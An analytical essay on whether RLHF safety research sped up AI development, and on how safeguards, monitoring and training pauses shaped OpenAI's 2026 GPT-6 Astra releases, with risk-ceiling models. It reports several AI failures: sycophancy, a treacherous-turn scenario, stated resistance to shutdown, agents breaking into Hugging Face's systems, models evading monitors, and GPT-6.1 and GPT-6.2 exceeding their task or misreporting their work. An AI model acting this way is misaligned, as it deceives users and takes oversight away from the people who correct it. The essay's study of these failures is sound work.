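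Human feedback now matters more for how a chatbot behaves than for how well it solves problems that a computer can check. Mistakes in that behavior can still force a company to withdraw a model. In spring 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the company's detailed explanation to a good report on a system outage. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that RLHF can make sycophancy worse because people often reward answers that agree with them, though they weren't sure how much of the problem RLHF caused.

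## The dispute over whether RLHF research did more harm than good

Many of RLHF's developers worked on it because they worried about dangerous AI, but some of their colleagues think the work increased the danger. The dispute peaked in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, when Paul Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) why he had worked on the method and would do so again. Christiano had led the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, and later ran the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models.

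### Christiano's defense

Since 2015, Christiano had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it toward the highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to have problems because people may be unable to judge the consequences of complicated actions. A system might also behave well until it could overpower its supervisors and then turn on them, which researchers call a treacherous turn.

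He worked on RLHF partly so that others would take these problems seriously. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked.

He also wanted to build more ambitious methods on top of it. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. In another, called recursive reward modeling, AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Both depend on training a model from a small number of human judgments that take a lot of effort to collect, which RLHF makes possible.

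As for the harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies could fix the most obvious faults in cruder ways. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have had strong reasons to develop it themselves. Safety researchers were also a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

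Christiano wrote that each project to improve RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. One example he gave was training models to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answer.

### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He meant extra spending across the whole industry, much of it inside Google, rather than Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI that same month.

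ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, new conversation data and a free website, so Habryka overstated the case when he called RLHF more or less the only difference between them. Christiano thought the website and the chat format mattered much more than RLHF, and that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted that anyone could have written enough good examples to control the model as finely as RLHF did, especially to keep it from saying the controversial things that had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

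In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated Sydney as a test of the next best alternative to RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The chatbot was at least viable enough for Microsoft to keep it online after limiting the length of conversations.

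One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's effect on deployment, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to consider its worst answers.

### Nielsen's objection

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to practical alignment work in general. He compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, he thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. He called the work a dilemma, because people may need it to have any chance of building safe systems, but it also brings dangerous ones closer. He didn't conclude that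 it should stop.

Two years later he was more critical. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of AI far more capable than people is the power it would give whoever uses it, for example to design a deadly virus. That danger exists even if people keep control of the AI. He describes alignment as "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because customers, governments and the press want well-behaved products. The market does much less to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. In a June 2025 postscript, he uses the example of RLHF and writes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made a catastrophe more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

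On the other side, Nielsen reports, some people at the large companies tell him that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. A common strategy, he says, assumes that superintelligent AI is inevitable, so the best course is to align it and then use it to help solve everything else. He replies that this relies on the companies that are racing to build the technology to also develop the institutions for governing it, without being corrupted by the power they gain.

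Nielsen's objection and Habryka's require different evidence. If RLHF and its successors made very capable systems safe, Habryka's objection would be much weaker, since speeding up AI by a few months would be a small harm by comparison. Nielsen's worry would remain, because an obedient system also obeys people who want to do harm.

### How soon would others have done it?

Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He thought John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the idea if someone had convinced him that it would help sell AI. Habryka would have been more persuaded by RLHF teams at other companies that had no connection to Christiano.

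The early RLHF projects at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not independent discoveries. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback. One of the project's leaders, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models before moving to DeepMind. Anthropic, which also used RLHF before ChatGPT came out, was founded by former OpenAI staff.

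Other companies adopted RLHF within months of ChatGPT's release. This shows that the method was easy to copy once a product had proved its value, but not how long companies would have taken to find it unaided. Habryka noted that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without an unconnected company building its own version. The gap was about two and a half years, which makes his point slightly stronger. But a delay of many years seems unlikely, because the idea is simple and the commercial reward is large.

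One commenter objected that, by the replaceability argument, Christiano's contribution did no good as well as no harm, since others would have done the same work anyway. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to get something done sooner. That is fair, but an earlier start brings forward the harm as well as the benefit. His defense is strongest if the early work gave safety researchers years of practice with RLHF but didn't change when companies adopted it, because they waited until their models were good enough to sell.

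Habryka also recalled, though he said he might have the details wrong, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF would matter much commercially. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano reasoned that if it would, people trying to build more capable AI would already have been working on it. That reasoning can mislead, because companies had overlooked a method that they all wanted a few years later.

### How large was the speed-up?

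The two men's disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had looked once they put numbers on it. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting spending inside large companies. He thought this might vary by about half from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which he found reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

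Christiano had objected that claims like this add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because, when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many things can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the total variation.

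With investment defined this broadly, Christiano was willing to accept the figure, since $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of the total. He and Habryka still disagreed about timing. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AI able to do most human work would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward such AI than most investment does, and he saw some chance that the race had a much larger effect.

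Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would put it much lower. All of these are guesses, and nobody can measure how far a product brought forward a technology that does not exist yet.

Later events haven't settled the dispute. Investment in AI has grown enormously, as we would expect if Habryka's account of a race is right. But the models also became much more capable, and investors would have noticed that without ChatGPT, though perhaps later. Since 2024, many of the gains in mathematics and programming have come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. RLHF had little to do with those methods, so its direct contribution to later progress is probably smaller than its contribution to the initial public excitement.

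### Did earlier attention help?

Even a large speed-up could be worth it if people started paying attention to the danger earlier. Christiano thought holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He also expected researchers to do most of the effective safety work on systems close to being dangerous, because only those would show the failures that matter. By that reasoning, losing a week in 2018 mattered little, since so few people were working on the problem.

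Suppose 100 people work on AI safety until the public notices AI, and 400 afterward. The effect of a product then depends on whether it brings forward the date when the public notices, the date when dangerous systems arrive, or both.

| Public attention comes earlier by | Dangerous systems come earlier by | Change in safety work done before dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 1,200 researcher-weeks lost |
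| 0 weeks | 12 weeks | 4,800 researcher-weeks lost |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 2,000 researcher-weeks gained |

RLHF could have helped if it brought forward public attention to AI by much more than it brought forward dangerous AI. Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have started paying attention by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on his account ChatGPT gave the public little extra time to scrutinize AI.

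The attention did produce some government action. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a law that the European Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

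Habryka had feared that regulation would be harder once Microsoft and Google were racing. Another commenter expected large companies to welcome rules that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Events have partly supported both predictions. OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an AI safety bill in California, which the governor vetoed. Scrutiny clearly increased as the companies raced, but it is hard to argue that it slowed them.

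One commenter also questioned the assumption behind Christiano's argument about abrupt progress, that people who held back now would rush later. They could decide not to, and while the assumption seems realistic for competing companies, it might not hold if governments had stepped in first.

### Does the safety gain carry over to more capable systems?

RLHF could also remove a system's visible faults while leaving dangerous ones hidden. Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which companies penalize their customer service chatbots for false or offensive answers, and such answers become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Years later, when far more capable systems are caught faking data or stealing money, companies respond with the same kind of training. Reported incidents fall again,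 as they would if the training had worked, but the systems have instead learned to avoid being caught.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. They can also deliberately give a model a weak supervisor and have stronger ones check whether the model learned to mislead the weak one, which creates a realistic example of the feared failure. He also doubted that visible faults force companies to look for deep solutions, and thought that without RLHF they would have patched the same faults with cruder methods.

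Some critics also argued that RLHF makes a model's behavior more dangerous than plain text prediction does. Anthropic had found that models trained with RLHF often expressed a desire not to be shut down. But another commenter pointed out that large enough models showed much the same behavior without RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

Later developments partly support both sides. Some of the feedback that developers train on now comes from other AI models, roughly as Christiano had hoped. But in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT, which showed that training on approval can create faults as well as remove them. Users noticed the flattery quickly, but they might miss a fault designed to escape their attention, which is what Karnofsky worries about.

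The more ambitious methods also took longer than planned. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He called this the best argument against the impact of his work. Most of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models anyway, so safety researchers could have spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale and let others develop RLHF.

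The evidence for Nielsen's worry is different because it concerns working safety measures that other people remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have put few or no safeguards against biological weapons in its models. A company can use RLHF to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but the model's popularity encourages others to build similar models that don't refuse them.

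### Careful and reckless developers

According to a newer argument, from 2026, safety research can backfire even if it doesn't make AI more useful. Suppose researchers show that models need more testing before release, but no law requires it. Careful developers adopt the tests and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and move ahead. Whichever developer is ahead then widens its lead by attracting more investment and using its better models to speed up its own research.

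In an invented example, a careful and a reckless developer are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if the careful one wins and 30 percent if the reckless one does, for an average of 20 percent. New safety methods halve the careful developer's risk to 5 percent but slow it down. If its chance of winning falls below 40 percent, the average risk rises above 20 percent. If a law made both developers use the methods, leaving them equally likely to win, and the methods halved both risks, the average would fall to 10 percent.

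The argument holds only if safety is expensive, and its proponent concedes that this premise may be its weakest part. The main evidence is that Anthropic lost business when the US government labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. But the leading companies' models are still about equally capable, even though the companies have different attitudes to safety, so the predicted gap in capability hasn't appeared yet.

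RLHF does not fit this argument well, because it improved the product and reckless companies wanted it too. One criticism therefore applies to safety work that makes AI easier to sell, which spreads to everyone and may speed up the whole industry. The other applies to safety work that takes money and time, which may spread only to careful developers and weaken them. Regulation would help a great deal with the second problem, by making all developers spend that money and time, but would do little about the first unless it also limited deployment.

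### Screening out capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a rule that would have counted against most RLHF research. They ask researchers to measure how much a new method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general abilities such as accuracy and reasoning. They call gains in general ability, a side effect of the safety work, "capabilities externalities." Under their rule, a method should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have, and the most cautious researchers should choose methods that barely change general ability.

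They use training on human preferences as an example of what can go wrong. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to summarize or program the way they like can amount to making it smarter. Their example of safer research is anomaly detection, which means getting a system to recognize unfamiliar inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some techniques improve anomaly detection while barely increasing accuracy.

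Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to people who say they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. They reply that researchers can work on many neglected safety problems now, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. They doubt that a well-meaning company can justify racing ahead by promising to be more careful than its rivals, because it probably couldn't keep a large lead.

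However, the rule tests only whether a method makes a model more capable, not whether it makes a company more willing to deploy one. The miners' lamp would have passed, yet it led people to mine new seams. A filter that stopped a chatbot from insulting people and changed nothing else would also pass, and might be all a company needed to release it. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the danger that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, and that the field should be on guard in future. Their answer doesn't cover cases where safety really improves and people deploy more because of it.

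### Whether safety scores measure safety

Two years later, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), Hendrycks and a larger group checked whether common safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have had no chat training, on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. For chat and base models separately, they used the weighted combination of those scores that best separated the models as a single capability score. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

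A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The figures below are for the chat models.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by AI models | 78.7% |
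| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A developer could therefore raise its score on several of these safety tests just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also found it hard to guess in advance which tests were independent of capability. Two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with capability of 95.5 and 20.1 percent.

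These numbers don't show that RLHF only makes models more capable. All the chat models had some training in following instructions, so the differences between them probably came largely from general ability. InstructGPT's results against GPT-3 showed that training on preferences can change how people rate a model without making it larger. But once all developers train on preferences, people's ratings mostly reflect which model is more capable.

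The negative correlations may be more useful for choosing what to research. If flattery tends to get worse as models improve, developers can't count on ordinary progress to fix it. Work on such a problem is less likely to duplicate progress that would have happened anyway, although a company might still use the result to sell its product.

### Differential technological development

A broader rule is to consider the order in which technologies arrive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) defines differential technological development as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make the world safer. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

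The rule is easy to apply to a vaccine and a bioweapon, but harder with research that advances both safety and danger. Suppose a project brings a good method for supervising advanced AI forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by one. The result is a net gain of five months for safety. If the project instead brings the method forward by one month and dangerous AI by three, the result is a net loss of two months.

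On this measure, even Habryka's higher estimate of 16 weeks would be acceptable if RLHF research had brought forward the safety methods needed for dangerous systems by more than that. Nobody knows whether it did. Christiano has admitted that most of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, which suggests that the gain was smaller than he had hoped.

Nielsen suggests that researchers ask a simpler question, whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up abilities elsewhere in society, especially in government and in defenses against dangerous technologies. He thinks the second is nearly always better. RLHF plainly fails this test, but so would almost anything that makes a company's AI safer and more popular. The test makes sense if the main danger is the spread of power, but much less sense if it is losing control of AI, because the companies are building the systems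 that would have to stay under control.

### The cost of avoiding useful work

Christiano's strongest reply to all these rules is that safety researchers who refused to work on anything that made AI more useful might end up avoiding engineering altogether. They would have methods nobody had tried on a real system and little experience making complicated ideas work. He compared trying to slow AI by keeping it unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

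Getting developers to adopt safety methods is also a problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves recommend reducing the performance lost to safety features, because future developers will weigh drawbacks against benefits. They also cite a report for the US Defense Department which estimated that about three-quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Researchers who wait until a method has no commercial use may find that developers have already settled on a less safe design.

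One compromise raised in these discussions was to let companies develop RLHF, since they needed it for their products, while safety researchers worked on the problems it wouldn't solve. Leaving the work to companies makes sense when a company gets most of the benefit of fixing a fault, as with a chatbot that insults its customers. It works less well for dangers that affect everyone, or that won't appear until systems are much more capable, because no single company has much reason to pay for research on them.

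For RLHF, the compromise looks better now than it could have in 2017. Researchers now know that the follow-up methods needed much larger models, and that companies would pay for human feedback once they saw it work. Christiano knew neither when he started, and most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought the method would never be practical.

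## Safeguards as the condition for releasing AI models in 2026

Safety work helped OpenAI justify releasing ChatGPT, but people still argue about how much it mattered. It was a formal condition for the release of GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI launched in September 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, grades models by the harm their abilities could do. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development, and OpenAI must judge those safeguards good enough before it releases the model.

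### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

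OpenAI was already dealing with a serious accident from July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

The August finding about Astra led to further limits. OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every run in which the model could use tools. On 18 August, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many of these workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold.

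On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It announced on the same page that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

By then OpenAI had also restarted the large training run, on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the safeguards enabled both the release and the training of stronger models.

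### The safeguards OpenAI gave as reasons

OpenAI named two dangers that the safeguards had to cover. Someone might use Astra to attack computer systems, or Astra might do so without anyone asking it to.

To limit misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added filters around the model, and made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky. In tests where someone tries to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

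The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. Harm from misuse would still rise if Astra received more than about 4.8 times as many such requests, or if each success did more than 4.8 times as much damage. The second is a real possibility, because OpenAI had moved Astra up a whole danger level. But the filters should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. The comparison may also overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that older models do badly on similar tests partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

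OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitoring to guard against unauthorized actions. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

The monitoring uses other AI systems to check Astra's reasoning and actions, and it stops work that looks unauthorized. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

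The weakest part of the case for release was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The company pointed out that Astra was also less likely to break the rules. Six days after release, it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

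### A release with conditions

The safeguards limited what customers could do with GPT-6 Astra at launch. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model would do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders. The company also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

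Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. But OpenAI only briefly limited who could use Astra for ordinary work, and planned to give the model to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Safety work therefore allowed OpenAI to release Astra for most uses while keeping the most dangerous ones unavailable to most people.

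It also helped OpenAI sell the model. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In *The Work Now Within Reach*, a message aimed at businesses, Friar (2026) called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Customers who believe this will probably give Astra longer tasks and check its work less often. This risk compensation could use up part of the gain from better alignment, even if OpenAI's own decisions were sound.

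It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have released Astra without the new safeguards. Its own rule forbade doing so, and the company accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. But a delay of less than four weeks doesn't show whether OpenAI would have followed the rule if the safeguards had taken a year to build.

### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

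Risk assessment prevented a release here, much as the Harvard laboratory tests weakened the case for calcite. This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, since the company gave up a release it wanted while competing closely with Anthropic.

The delay lasted about seven weeks. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's main findings, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests.

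OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which also had a reporting fault. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. But if the standard was to do at least as well as the last public model, OpenAI relaxed it on this point. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores mean a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

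GPT-6.2 was also the first OpenAI release that the company rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

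The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

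Anthropic wrote in a post of 31 August that it had similarly halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later resumed part of the training. Anthropic remained competitive after the pause. By mid-November it was about to list its shares, and OpenAI was advertising GPT-6.2 by comparing it with Anthropic's best model.

In these cases, safety work first closed the way and then reopened it, ending a restraint that the companies had put on themselves.

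### How a fixed ceiling turns safety into capability

When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI required more protection and released the model once it judged the remaining risk low enough. This amounts to a limit on risk, though OpenAI does not quantify it.

In Trammell's model of a single developer, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability or deployment and S is safety work. If a regulator required C/S to stay at or below 0.05, the chance of catastrophe would be at most 4.9 percent. The developer could then raise C in proportion to any increase in S. For example, a developer at the limit that doubled S could also double C, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 4.9 percent.

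The table compares this with two other rules. Under the second, the regulator halves the ceiling whenever safety work quadruples. Under the third, the regulator fixes C itself. The percentages are the chances of catastrophe when the developer goes as far as the rule allows.

| Safety work S | Fixed ceiling | Tightening ceiling | Fixed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C = 0.1, 4.9% | C = 0.1, 4.9% | C = 0.1, 4.9% |
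| 8 | C = 0.4, 4.9% | C = 0.2, 2.5% | C = 0.1, 1.2% |
| 32 | C = 1.6, 4.9% | C = 0.4, 1.2% | C = 0.1, 0.3% |

A fixed ceiling is still much better than no rule. With S at 8 and k at 1, Trammell's developer would choose C = 7 if there were no rule, and accept a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling also gives developers a strong reason to pay for safety research, because that is how they gain permission to build more.

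A tightening ceiling weakens that reward, because quadrupling safety work lets the developer only double C instead of quadrupling it. A developer that expects the ceiling to fall may also be slow to report its progress. Holding deployment fixed removes the reward. The best choice depends on how much the extra capability is worth to everyone and whether developers would do the safety research without the reward.

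All three rules depend on an accurate estimate of S. If the assessors think the safeguards are three times as effective as they are, a developer assessed at the 0.05 ceiling is actually at 0.15, and the chance of catastrophe is 14 percent.

### A ceiling and a deadline

A more detailed model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts the ceiling on risk per month. An AI lab divides its computing power among customers, research on capability and research on safety. The danger in any month is

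hazard = (a + b × v) / M

where a is the danger of operating the current model and b is the danger added by each unit of capability gained. The lab gains capability at speed v, and M is the factor by which everything it has learned about safety reduces both dangers. If the hazard may not exceed c, the fastest permitted speed is

v = (c × M − a) / b

With invented values of c = 0.05, a = 0.3 and b = 1, the lab may advance at a speed of 0.2 when M is 10. If safety research doubles M to 20, the permitted speed rises to 0.7, which is 3.5 times as fast. Speed more than doubles because operating the current model uses up less of the allowance. The monthly risk stays the same. The lab runs less total risk on the way to any particular milestone because it gets there sooner, but it also reaches more dangerous systems sooner.

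In the model, a regulator promises to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a set time so that a foreign rival can't catch up. The main result is that no regulator can guarantee both without knowing that safety research is at least moderately productive, and nobody has yet measured how productive it is.

The paper illustrates this with the scenario from Gan's study of racing labs, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator will accept 12 more months, for a total of 30. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.

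If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger that much. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months isn't enough. A workable plan needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than that, because the lab also has to develop the technology. The lab could spend the first year on safety alone, then develop at the usual pace while using all spare computing power for safety. It would then keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and the chance of catastrophe would be at most 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, losing 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

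The model depends on the assumptions that the lab obeys, that outside assessors can measure the hazard, and that what researchers learn about today's models will keep protecting later ones. The last assumption looks doubtful for monitoring, because Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 evaded monitors better than Astra did. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the same plan works only if safety research is more productive than assumed in the scenario.

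### Fixing the speed instead

A regulator could instead fix how the lab divides its computing power, for example by reserving a quarter for safety and limiting capability research to 7.7 percent. In the scenario, development then takes 30 months however well the safety research goes, so better results reduce only the risk. Under a ceiling, better results shorten the delay, which rises to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed.

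If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they slow the lab down and it spends longer operating each dangerous model. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares for safety and customers lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. It can do harm because it delays the lab mostly near the end, when the lab is operating its most dangerous models.

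### Would competitors release something worse?

People who defend releases like Astra's argue that similar models are coming anyway, so it is better if the first ones are well protected. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that he felt great urgency to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. OpenAI also wants defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers get models as good as Astra.

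The argument about defenders is stronger, provided they have enough time to make repairs. The argument about competitors works better for accidents than for attacks. A business that uses Astra instead of a less reliable model is less likely to suffer unauthorized actions. But an attacker will look for the least protected model that can do the job, and OpenAI's safeguards can't prevent attacks that use a rival's model. Releasing Astra may even push rivals to hurry.

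In Gan's model of racing labs, a single lab that slows down lowers the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. This supports the view that OpenAI couldn't have achieved much by holding back Astra on its own. The model also suggests that voluntary audits would help little. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but not for speed limits or penalties. The audits could make each lab safer, but every lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

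### Who judges the safeguards?

The main objection to OpenAI's system is that the company writes the rules, tests the model, judges the safeguards and profits from the release. It can also change the rules when a model is nearly ready. On 18 August, while still preparing Astra for release, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since the company wants them to cover training as well as release, but OpenAI could also loosen them this way.

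In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still paused some training that summer, so a company can pause without a pledge. But the change removed the assurance that Anthropic would pause when a rival was close behind and pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

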